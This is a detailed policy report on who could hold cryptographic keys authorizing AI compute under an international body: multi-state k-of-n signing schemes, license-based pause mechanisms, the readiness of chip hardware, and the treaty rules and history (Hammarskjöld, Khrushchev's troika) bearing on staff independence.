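# International organizations and their staff as custodians of AI compute authorization

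## What it would mean for an international body to authorize AI computing

International authorization of AI compute is a proposal that large AI computers run only with cryptographic approval from a body set up by several states. "AI compute" means the specialized chips and data centers that companies use to train and run advanced AI models. The body would hold a secret key, and the chips would check for a signature made with that key before doing certain kinds of work. No such body exists. Supporters often compare the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states use nuclear material for peaceful purposes.

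The arrangement's success would depend partly on the chips, but at least as much on whether the staff of an international organization, or a panel of governments, could hold this power without losing it to the state or company that wanted it most.

### Why governments could control computing power

AI chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power, whereas a trained AI model is a file that people can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, bases its case for controlling AI through compute largely on this difference. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, takes an enormous amount of compute, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The training runs on large clusters of chips, which are easier to find than data or algorithms. Suppliers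 can withhold chips from a buyer, and inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Very few firms make these chips, and TSMC of Taiwan alone manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, found bottlenecks similar to TSMC at two other steps in the chip supply chain. ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Nvidia in the United States designs the chips. At each of these steps, a single supplier has 80% or more of the world market. A coalition that wanted a lock in every new chip would therefore have to persuade only a few firms, but it would also need the support of the governments whose laws apply to them.

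The technical obstacles are considerable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expected on-chip verification to take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's compute. Rival states would need chips that detect tampering, joint audits to rule out secret backdoors, and guarded supply chains to stop smuggling. Expert estimates in the brief range from an optimistic two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Who should hold the keys becomes a practical question only if the optimists are closer to being right.

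### What an authorization key does

Authorization relies on digital signatures. A keyholder has a secret key, and the chip maker stores a matching public key in every chip. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature, which the chips check with the public key. To run a large job, an operator sends the keyholder a request that names the chips and describes the work. A keyholder who approves signs the request and sends it back, and the chips run the job if the signature is valid. Changing the signed request makes the signature invalid, so an operator cannot use permission for one cluster on another.

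A time-limited approval works as an operating license, a signed permission that a chip needs to run normally. If chips stop or are restricted when the license expires, the keyholder can halt an AI project by not signing a new one, and so can anyone who cuts the keyholder's communications. If chips keep running, a state that wants to continue forbidden work need only delay the decision. Designers can also require signatures from a set number of keyholders, so that one stolen key is not enough to authorize a chip.

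A weaker form of authorization needs no special chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board described a system in which a developer would notify its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company renting out the computers would confirm the notice before granting access. This could grow into a licensing system for developers. It would still rely on the cloud company and that company's government to deny access.

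Advocates do not want any one company to hold this power because companies already make most of the important decisions about frontier AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector, and that developers themselves set the risk thresholds at which they would hold a model back. A company that held its own authorization key would likewise approve its own computing. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) describe the leading laboratories as able to alter global security faster than states and international organizations can design regulations.

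A single government is an awkward holder of the key for a different reason. It could switch off the data centers of rivals and dependents while leaving its own running, so no rival would knowingly install chips that the key could disable. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentioned the coercive power of being able to withdraw compute, and warned that concentrated AI capability could enable authoritarian capture.

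The UN Scientific Advisory Board considered hardware mechanisms especially attractive where nobody can find an auditor whom all sides trust. That holds for measurement, since a chip can report what it has done without an auditor present. But an authorization key still requires a trusted third party to hold it, because somebody has to decide when to sign.

### Who might hold the key

States create an international organization through a treaty that sets out its purpose and powers. The member states usually meet as a full assembly once a year or less often. Between those meetings, a smaller governing board of representatives from some of the members instructs and oversees the organization. The secretariat, the permanent staff under a director-general or secretary-general, does the daily work. Its employees are international civil servants, who keep their nationalities but may take instructions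 only from the organization. Money comes from assessed contributions, which members are legally obliged to pay, and from voluntary contributions, which donors often earmark for purposes they choose. The IAEA follows this pattern, with a board of 35 states. Such an organization has no territory or police. Its offices are in a host country, and it depends on its members to carry out its decisions.

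That structure has three possible custodians. The first is the secretariat. The director-general, or officers with delegated authority, would hold the key, judge each request against criteria in the treaty, and sign or refuse much as a national regulator does. A permanent staff can build up expertise, respond at any hour, and decide similar cases consistently. But its members have contracts, bank accounts and families, which a determined government could use to put pressure on them.

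On a panel of states, several governments would each hold a key. Nobody can dismiss a government, and a large one is hard to intimidate. But governments would sign or refuse according to their interests, and might trade a signature for a concession on an unrelated matter. Many would also struggle to understand what they were signing. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

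Under the mixed arrangement, a secretariat would examine requests and sign the ordinary ones, while a panel of states would appoint its head, set the rules and keep the right to overrule it. This looks most like existing organizations. The staff would control authorization if their signature took effect unless the states objected. If the states had to agree first, they would have control, and the secretariat would be their technical adviser.

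### Inspecting and authorizing

The comparison with the IAEA is limited because the agency inspects, whereas a keyholder would authorize. Under the agency's safeguards system of inspections, measurements and record checks, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors verify the declaration. The state's own regulator licenses the reactor, and the IAEA does not switch it off. If inspectors find something wrong or the state denies them access, the director-general reports to the agency's board, which can take the matter to the UN Security Council.

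A keyholder would have to consent before the computing could take place. A government that dislikes an inspector's finding can dispute it for years while its plants keep running, but a government that fails to get a keyholder's signature could lose the use of its machines the same day. Governments would therefore have a stronger motive to pressure the keyholder, and a new opportunity to do so at each renewal. Capture, in which a body that formally serves all its members in practice serves one state, coalition or funder, would also do more damage. A captured inspectorate can hide or invent a violation, whereas a captured keyholder could shut down one side's computing and leave the other side's running.

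The IAEA's experience is therefore evidence about a body with less power than a keyholder for AI computing would have. States that managed to influence the agency would probably have tried harder to influence a keyholder. When the agency did resist pressure, less was at stake, so one cannot assume that a keyholder would do as well.

Some arrangements lie between the two. For example, an international agency could certify national AI regulators, and chip-exporting states could agree to sell chips only to countries with a certified regulator. The agency would assess each country every few years but would not review individual training runs.

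### What would make a keyholder credible

A state that lets someone else authorize the work in its data centers needs reason to expect that the authorizer will sign when the agreed rules permit the work and refuse when they forbid it, even if a powerful member wants the opposite. The most obvious threat is removal, because a director-general whom members can replace at will has little reason to refuse the most powerful ones. A government may also target the director-general personally, through financial sanctions, a denied visa, a criminal charge or pressure on relatives. It can withhold its contributions until the organization cannot pay its engineers. If members vote on the decision, a coalition can gather enough votes to order a signature that the rules forbid, or to deny one to an opponent.

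A custodian safe from all of this could still be useless if it didn't understand requests well enough to notice false descriptions of the work, or if it answered too late to matter.

These requirements can conflict. A director-general whom nobody can dismiss can resist bullying but can also ignore justified complaints. Requiring more signatures makes misuse harder, but it slows down proper approvals and lets a smaller group block them. The people who best understand frontier training mostly work for the companies that would apply for permission, so a secretariat that recruits for competence may become less independent of those companies. License fees could free the secretariat from dependence on national treasuries, but could also give it a financial reason to approve applications. Keeping the signers' identities secret would protect them from threats but make them hard to hold to account.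 Designers would have to choose whether to guard more against wrongful approvals or wrongful shutdowns, and accept weaker protection against the other.

### The political position at the end of 2026

The location of the machines limits what any agreement could achieve. In 2025, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else, according to the count used by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. An agreement without the United States would miss three quarters of that compute, and one without either country would cover a tenth.

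The American government has been hostile to global governance of AI. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, record that in September 2025 it stayed away from the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion. It had argued in the Security Council the day before that centralized control and global governance would stifle innovation and empower authoritarian uses of AI. That objection applies much more strongly to a body that could turn off data centers.

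Other governments moved in the opposite direction in 2026, but none of their initiatives creates a keyholder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. On 9 November, nine heads of state or government and the chief executives of nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call. Neither the United States nor China signed. In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training, so each company keeps its own off switch. Oversight rests with national authorities. The signatories' only step toward joint machinery was to agree to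 explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents and early warnings.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to agree on a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called for common methods to evaluate and verify risks when he spoke to the Security Council the next day. He named aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that people trust because their makers are accountable for them. This is a case for regulating AI companies, and a government could accept all of it without giving anyone outside its borders the power to authorize AI computing.

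The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, followed on 30 November with a plan for a "Manchester Compact", set out in the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain hopes to agree the compact during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Under it, humans would be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check developers' work. The announcement names no new institution to do any of this.

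No international body holds the keys to AI computing, so the evidence has to come from plans for such a body and from the records of bodies with lesser powers. Published designs contain the proposed signing rules, and founding treaties set out who may appoint, instruct and dismiss officials. The histories of agency heads, officials placed under sanctions and the IAEA's inspectors indicate how well treaty protections hold under pressure. Voting and veto records are relevant mainly to a panel of states, while budget and staffing records help in judging whether a secretariat could stay solvent and keep its expertise. Statistical studies can test whether the influence seen in famous cases is widespread, and the dates of past emergency decisions give some idea of how fast a custodian might act.

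## Published designs for keys held by states or by a secretariat

Researchers who want to control AI chips through approvals disagree about who should grant them. Some would distribute signing keys among governments, while others would leave the decision to an agency's staff. Readers can work out from a published design who could permit a computation, who could stop it, and whether any of the rules conflict, but not how a government or a director-general would use that power.

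### How a chip would check the approval of several states

The most detailed scheme uses a device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can block work that breaks a stored set of rules. One rule might forbid training above a certain amount of compute unless the model passes safety tests. Breaking into the enclosure erases the device's secret keys and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

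*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which states would hold the keys. During assembly, the manufacturer would store in each guarantee processor the public keys of a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs. To change the rules, the approvers would agree on a firmware update and each sign it with its own secret key. The processor would install the update only if all had signed. Each update would have an expiry date, perhaps three months away, tracked by a clock inside the device. Early updates might last only a month, so that owners would quickly install repairs for newly found faults.

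The owner would have to install a newer update before the expiry date. If the approvers could not agree on an update, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, could sign an extension of the current rules. Without either, the device would lock or fall back on a baseline ruleset, a restrictive set of permissions that the approvers could not take away.

Aarne and Petrie want every approver to sign new rules so that no group can use the rules against a rival. This means that the approver least worried about AI determines how strict the rules can be, and that agreement takes longer as approvers are added. Smaller states could share one key as a bloc. The chip would check the bloc's signature but not how the bloc reached its decision, so the members would have to trust whoever held their key to follow their vote.

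Even if states held every key, an international body would still have the sensitive work of setting the design standard and overseeing the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest that factory machines might need approval from the body's representative before making a different chip. Anyone who altered the public keys stored in devices during assembly could decide whose signatures the devices later accepted, so testers would examine a random sample of finished devices in detail. Sampling one device in a thousand would give them a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

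### Five keyholders under three rules

The alternative to unanimity is a k-of-n rule, under which an approval counts once k of the n keyholders have signed. The blocking minority, the smallest group that can prevent an approval, is n − k + 1 holders, because their refusal leaves only k − 1 who could sign. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs at least n − k votes to block new rules by itself, which is one too few. With five holders and four required signatures, n − k is 1, but if one holder refuses, the other four can still approve.

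Suppose that five states hold one key each, and that chips stop when their license expires.

| Rule | Signatures needed to permit computing | Refusals needed to stop it | On expiry, if one state has refused | On expiry, if two states have refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must sign | 5 | 1 | Chips stop | Chips stop |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | Chips keep running on a new license | Chips stop |
| Any one suffices | 1 | 5 | Chips keep running on a new license | Chips keep running on a new license |

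If all five states must sign, any one of them can stop the computing by not signing, and the loss of a single key would also stop it. Under the 4-of-5 rule, any two states can stop the computing, and any four can permit it over the fifth's objection. If one signature is enough, a single state can permit work that the other four consider dangerous.

The rules also differ in how well they withstand accidents and theft. If each state independently failed to answer one request in twenty, about 23% of requests would fail if all five must sign, about 2% under 4-of-5, and fewer than one in a million if any one signature suffices. The order reverses for wrongful approvals. A thief with a one-in-twenty chance of obtaining each state's signature would succeed about 23% of the time under the any-one rule, but only about three times in 100,000 under 4-of-5. Governments do not act independently, however.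 Under 4-of-5, two close allies could together block any request, and a bloc of four could approve requests without the fifth state.

Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity because four of the five states could otherwise act against the fifth. They could slow down a type of chip that the fifth mainly used, perhaps to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council did. Unequal votes can give a state a veto less openly. If approval takes 67 of 100 votes, a state with 34 can block it. One advantage of a supermajority is that the other states could restrain a country that was gathering too much power. States might agree to it if none of them could tell which would be outvoted.

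### What happens when nobody signs

If chips keep running when their authorization expires without a new signature, stopping a project takes an order with k signatures. Under a unanimity rule, the state running the project could block that order by withholding its own signature. A veto can stop computing only if chips shut down by default on expiry.

Aarne and Petrie's combination of unanimous approval for rule updates and majority approval for extensions separates the power to block new rules from the power to shut chips down. With five approvers, any one can block new rules, but the chips lock only if three refuse an extension. With only three approvers, two can block an extension, and they could threaten a lockdown to extract concessions from the third.

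Keeping the rules fixed is also dangerous, because a state that had secretly found a way around the current firmware could refuse to sign the fix and remain the only state not bound by them. Without any extensions, it could disable everyone else's chips by refusing every update, while its own kept running.

Making extensions easy would allow a different kind of cheating. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using them in some of its data centers. Chips can report which firmware they have installed, but a government could say that the chips still using the old rules had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each approver's secret key in a device that numbers its signatures and cannot sign two conflicting updates, but they leave the details to further research.

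One could also accept the lockdown, so that AI development would continue only with the consent of all the major states. Aarne and Petrie think this could be justified for a technology that might threaten everyone. The veto would do less economic damage if it covered only chips for research and development. Chips that run existing models could revert to the baseline ruleset, which might allow any computation on a small cluster and any model the authorities had already confirmed to be safe. But engineers would struggle to build such a ruleset into early devices, and major states would probably not accept an indefinite loss of frontier research.

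The length of a license also limits how fast a refusal can work. A keyholder who stops signing today stops a chip only when its current license runs out, which could be three months away. Weekly licenses would cut the wait to at most seven days, but they would also raise the number of signings from four a year to 52. A message could go missing or a government could make a threat at each signing.

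### Licenses that any one state can grant

Unlike a ruleset, which applies to all chips, an operating license can apply to a single owner's chips. In one version that Aarne and Petrie describe, each device needs a license from the government of the country where it is meant to operate. That government could disable missing chips, but it could also abuse its power over individual users. To guard against abuse, they suggest that a license from any one of several major states should be enough.

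With five such states, all five would have to refuse before a chip stopped. If the United States and China were both keyholders, for example, each could keep licensing its own companies' data centers indefinitely, even if the other objected. A smaller country would need the support of only one of the five. This is strong protection against a wrongful shutdown, but it makes the licenses useless for restraining any of the keyholders. The licenses would work mainly against groups that no major state wanted to protect, such as terrorists with stolen chips.

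Aarne and Petrie doubt that binding rules are the best use of the hardware. They compare such rules with an agreement under which chips only report what they have done, and states respond to violations by other means. In their model, two rivals each value continued cooperation at 1 and victory in an AI race at W, and count both defeat and catastrophe as 0. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first state to break the agreement would win a race that didn't, then breaking the agreement is worse than keeping it as long as W × (1 − c) × p is less than 1. If W is 1.5 and c is 10%, p must stay below 74%. Raising W to 2 lowers the limit to 56%.

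Under a reporting agreement, the other side can respond as soon as it detects a violation, but under signed rules its chips remain locked while the violator's do not, so p is higher. Aarne and Petrie, who worked out the signing scheme, conclude that a reporting agreement would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the risks that motivated it. They admit that it could collapse into a sudden race, since both sides would still have unrestricted chips. Their preference is nonetheless an argument against having keyholders at all.

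### A draft agreement between the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would rely mainly on human inspectors rather than cryptographic keys. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would set policy and adopt the budget. A Coalition Technical Body would in effect serve as the council's secretariat, tracking chips, reviewing training plans and proposing technical changes.

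Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the Council and gives each member a veto over decisions of the technical body. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall the Director-General at any time. Recall has no separate voting rule, so it would presumably require both countries to agree, whereas either country alone could block a second term.

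A Director-General who angered one of the two governments would therefore keep the post until the end of the fourth year and then lose it. One who wanted a second term would have a reason to please both governments, especially near the end of the first. That reason would disappear in the second term, because the draft allows no third. The text shows that this incentive exists, but the histories of real agency heads are better evidence of how strong it would be.

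If inaction posed a security risk, the Director-General could act alone to immediately change the limits on training, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both Council members approved it. Article III leaves unclear whether a member could use its general veto sooner and whether the Director-General could issue the same change again after it lapsed.

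Article IV would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the facility. The technical body would first receive the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute.

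This amounts to a 2-of-2 rule, under which either government can block any run in the monitored range. The inspectors would represent their governments, so the secretariat could not authorize training without them. It could refuse a run if the operator withheld data, and order a pause if a model showed worrying capabilities. But if the general veto applies to such orders, the United States or China could cancel a pause at a laboratory in its own country, and the secretariat could halt a run only if both governments allowed it.

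There could be many requests, because sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. Both countries would need an inspector on site for each such run. The technical body could exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, again subject to either government's veto.

According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a state could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that time, the Council and the technical body could take steps to ensure that the state did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. If the United States or China were leaving, it would still be on the Council and could veto the Council's part in those steps, unless the treaty suspended its vote.

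### Leaving the decision to an agency

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that could give a secretariat much more power. A central authority, either a national regulator or a treaty body, would license each chip to perform a fixed number of operations. Once the chip had used them up, it would shut down or slow severely until its operator obtained a new license. Renewals could be automatic in normal times. To pause AI development, the authority would stop granting them. It could also refuse to renew a single operator's licenses, for example because the chips had moved to a prohibited country.

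A license measured in operations runs out as it is used, so a cluster that trained around the clock would soon need a new one. An owner who had saved up unused allowances could keep training after a pause began, though an expiry date would limit this.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe licensing by a single authority but give no rule for how its members would vote. This is a 1-of-1 arrangement, so whoever controlled the authority could permit or stop everything. Al Ramiah and colleagues do suggest that several parties might have to act together to release a locked model. A treaty could require the same for licenses.

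A treaty could also require the authority to sign only after its member states had voted, but this would protect the members less than a voting rule built into the chip. A chip that requires signatures from four states will not run with only three. If one office signs for all the states, the chip will accept its signature even if the states voted against it.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes governing AI agents by popular vote. People affected by an agent would spend a special currency to support or oppose its operation, and the result would determine how much computing a signed license allowed. Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who give 4 units each would score 100 and defeat one opponent who gives 36 units and scores 36, so many small contributions can outweigh a larger one from a wealthy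 opponent. As with a vote of member states, the result would count only if whoever signed the license followed it. The proposal also excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, the main reason others want international authorization.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency with less direct power. The agency would set standards for frontier AI, monitor companies and data centers, and promote access to the technology's benefits. National regulators might approve individual training runs. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states found to comply with the agency's standards.

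Losing that status would hurt a state much more slowly than being refused a license. The state would keep its existing chips and fall behind as they became outdated. It would have time to contest a mistaken judgment, but the agency could not stop a dangerous training run right away. The exporting states would also have to enforce the restriction. Belfield says the key suppliers are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

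Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, and noted that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the arrangement. Such an agency could be accused of capture from the start, because its findings would decide who could buy chips from its members. Belfield also listed remote switch-off among the features that later chips might have, and the agency would become a keyholder if it controlled that feature.

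### How ready the hardware is

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative. Ansari gave the lowest rating to a system that requires several parties to sign before training can start, because nobody has built a prototype. Designers have yet to settle how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, and what to do when one does not respond. Off-switches inside chips and hardware-enforced licenses were one step higher, as technically plausible but still needing research and development. Physical inspections and export controls are already usable.

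Ansari estimated that the hardware most important for a treaty would take six to eight years or more, including about four years to spread widely enough. Governments can demand such hardware only while a few firms make the best chips. Ansari thought this period might end around 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. These estimates are one researcher's judgment of published work, and secret or commercial projects may be further along.

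Scher and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful. They expected it would take two to five years to develop chips that could withstand capable states, and thought engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips. In the meantime, their draft relies on inspectors with physical access.

Weaker licensing could be ready sooner. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that manufacturers could add it to existing chips through firmware within a year, although well-resourced attackers might defeat it. Ansari cites a RAND design in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate later, but this technique was not built to resist a government that has the chip in its own laboratory.

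Ansari does not think the locks have to be perfect. A state with a specialized laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be too expensive. A backdoor added at the factory is more serious because it could affect an entire production run. Ansari would therefore aim for chips on which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later.

Better engineering would not be enough if governments refused to install the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) identifies adoption, rather than technical feasibility, as the main obstacle and suggests subsidizing pilot projects in public services such as health. Ansari likewise calls remote switch-off politically speculative, because many states would object to giving anyone that much leverage over them.

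Even if every new chip had a lock, a keyholder's refusal to sign would not stop a hidden data center that used older chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include approval by an authority before training. They found control inside a monitored facility technically achievable, because in the worst case someone can cut the power. Finding hidden facilities is harder. Satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

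## What founding treaties say about staff independence and who decides

A chip can check that an official's signature is genuine, but not whether the official signed on a government's orders. Founding treaties address this problem by forbidding governments to instruct staff. They also do not let staff make the most important decisions, which limits what anyone could gain by pressuring them.

### The rule against outside instructions

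Most later texts follow Article 100 of the UN Charter (United Nations, *Chapter XV*). The Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and each member state promises not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff according to the General Assembly's regulations. The main hiring criteria are efficiency, competence and integrity, but recruitment should also be geographically broad.

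Article VII of the IAEA Statute, which opened for signature in 1956, closely repeats these rules and applies them even to the agency's guards. It also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, a protection that AI companies would want before handing over their training code. But recruiters must give due regard to members' contributions to the agency, so large contributors can argue for more posts. The Director General is also "subject to the control of the Board of Governors", which is made up of representatives of 35 states.

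For a keyholder, that last provision could matter more than the ban on instructions, because the ban covers only sources outside the agency and the Board is part of the agency. An ambassador who telephoned the Director General to demand a signature would break the rule, but could lawfully ask the Board to order it if the treaty left such decisions to the Board. These clauses therefore protect officials from a single government but not from a majority of governments. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the text reproduced by acts.co.za, makes the staff responsible only to the Conference, where all the member states sit, and to the smaller Executive Council.

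A state that breaks its promise not to pressure the staff faces little risk of punishment. The IAEA's General Conference can suspend a member for persistently violating the Statute, but only if the Board recommends it and two-thirds of the votes are in favor. A state with enough allies on the Board could pressure the staff without losing any rights.

### Oaths, immunities and tribunals

In their oath of office, UN officials personally promise to follow the treaty rule by acting only in the organization's interests and not accepting instructions from governments. The wording goes back to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, whose regulations required officials to keep "the interests of the League alone in view". Officials who break the promise can be disciplined, but the oath does not bind a government that makes threats.

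Legal immunity binds governments. Article XV of the IAEA Statute grants staff the immunities they need to do their work independently, so a member state should not prosecute an official for signing or refusing to sign an authorization. The details depend on separate agreements between the agency and its members. Draft IAEA staff regulations add that immunity exists for the agency's benefit. The Director General would decide whether to waive a staff member's immunity, and the Board could waive the Director General's. A hostile majority on the Board could therefore expose a Director General to prosecution.

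Staff also need somewhere to challenge a dismissal, because national courts generally cannot hear cases against an international organization. UN employees can go to the UN Dispute Tribunal and then to an appeals tribunal. IAEA and OPCW employees use the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization. The judges can annul a dismissal, but the UN may pay compensation, normally no more than two years' salary, instead of reinstating the employee. An officer dismissed for refusing to sign an improper authorization might win the case long after a successor had signed it. The tribunals also hear complaints only against the employer, not against a government that pressed for the dismissal.

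### Hammarskjöld's case for a neutral official

All these rules assume that someone can hold an international post without favoring a side. Dag Hammarskjöld's Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961) is the classic defense of that assumption. He was then the UN's Secretary-General, and the Soviet Union was accusing him of bias in running the UN's military operation in the Congo.

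An early plan for the League of Nations would have given it nine national secretaries, each with a national staff. The League's first Secretary-General, Eric Drummond, instead built a single staff that served only the League. These officials stayed out of politics, as British civil servants did. This neutrality worked as long as a higher political authority made the political choices.

The UN Charter made neutrality harder. Article 98 lets the General Assembly and the Security Council give the Secretary-General political tasks, and Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring threats to peace before the Council. Hammarskjöld therefore could not defend himself by saying he only carried out other people's decisions.

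The Congo was Hammarskjöld's main example. In July 1960 the Security Council authorized him to provide military assistance to the Congolese government in consultation with it. The government then split into rival centers of power, each backed by different member states. Hammarskjöld could ask the Council what to do, but it often had no majority for any answer. Some critics thought he should have stopped acting until it had one. He replied that the resolution was still in force, and that he had no right to abandon it just because carrying it out had become controversial.

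He thought an official in this position could still reduce the role of personal opinion. The Charter, international law and earlier resolutions provided some guidance. The official could also consult governments privately and set up advisory committees of states with opposing interests. Officials would still have to use some judgment, and for that he relied on their integrity. They may have sympathies, but they must notice them and keep them out of their decisions, as judges do. Two weeks later he told reporters that there was "no neutral man" but that there could be neutral action.

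Hammarskjöld relied on rules as well as character, and he approved of several choices governments made when they set up the UN. They refused to let states veto the hiring of their own nationals. They rejected a three-year term for the Secretary-General because so short a term might weaken the office's independence; the IAEA's Director General serves four years. They also refused to have deputies chosen the same way as the Secretary-General, since such deputies would answer to whoever elected them. Hammarskjöld added that the secretariat would struggle to remain international if more than about a third of its staff were on short-term appointments, mostly on loan from governments. The UN also held that dismissing an employee merely because a government was suspicious of them would amount to taking instructions from that government.

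### Khrushchev's case for three heads

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, in his *Address to the UN General Assembly* (1960), proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one representing the Western military bloc, one the socialist states and one the neutral states. He defended the idea ten days later at the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960).

Khrushchev accused Secretary-General Hammarskjöld of using UN troops in the Congo to help the colonial powers, but he did not think a better Secretary-General would solve the problem. He objected that one man had to interpret and carry out decisions for three groups of states with conflicting interests, and said there had never been any saints on earth. He conceded that the West would not trust a candidate from a socialist country, called this understandable, and asked why the socialist countries should then trust a candidate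 favored by the West.

Khrushchev's argument was strongest on proposals for an international army. If the Secretary-General commanded it, he said, the fate of millions could depend on one person's conscience, and capitalists, communists and neutrals had different ideas of what conscience required. He also argued that one-sided decisions would not work, because the West could no longer impose them on the socialist countries by force. States that the UN treated unfairly would ignore it and rely on their own strength.

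He knew the main objection, that three heads would paralyze the organization. He answered that they would seek wise decisions that took all three interests into account. This is the weakest part of his case. If the blocs could not trust one another enough to share a single official, he needed to explain why their representatives would agree. King Hussein of Jordan, who spoke next, called the proposal a thinly concealed attempt to destroy the UN.

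Hammarskjöld argued that an official could act impartially, and Khrushchev argued that rival governments could not safely rely on officials to do so. Both may be right. An AI treaty could make governments less dependent on an official's impartiality by using rules that outsiders can check. If the only condition for the keyholder's signature was that a training run stayed below a fixed amount of compute, governments could check the decision against the measurements. They would have to trust the keyholder's judgment if the keyholder instead had to decide whether a model's abilities were too dangerous.

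Requiring three heads to agree is a 3-of-3 rule. Deadlock at the UN usually means that the organization does nothing, but if chips stop working when their authorization expires, deadlock would shut down data centers. A 2-of-3 rule would make deadlock less likely, but it would let the neutral head settle every dispute between the other two and would not give the Soviet Union the veto it wanted.

The Soviet Union made the same demand in the Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests. The Press' *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961), a New Zealand editorial, reported that Moscow had withdrawn its agreement to a single neutral administrator. Moscow's reason, according to a Soviet memorandum quoted in Papers Past's *Meeting On Germany Sought By Russia*, was that neither side could gain an advantage with three administrators. American officials thought the veto would end independent inspection altogether, according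 to the U.S. Department of State's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1961).

In the U.S. Department of State's *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*, the American negotiators planned to answer that they had already offered the Soviet side parity on the control commission, the body of states above the administrator. If rivals had equal weight there, they could accept one administrator below it, and the same reasoning applies to AI. When the Soviet leader met President Kennedy in Vienna that June, he repeated that no person was neutral and called control in such circumstances a form of espionage, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

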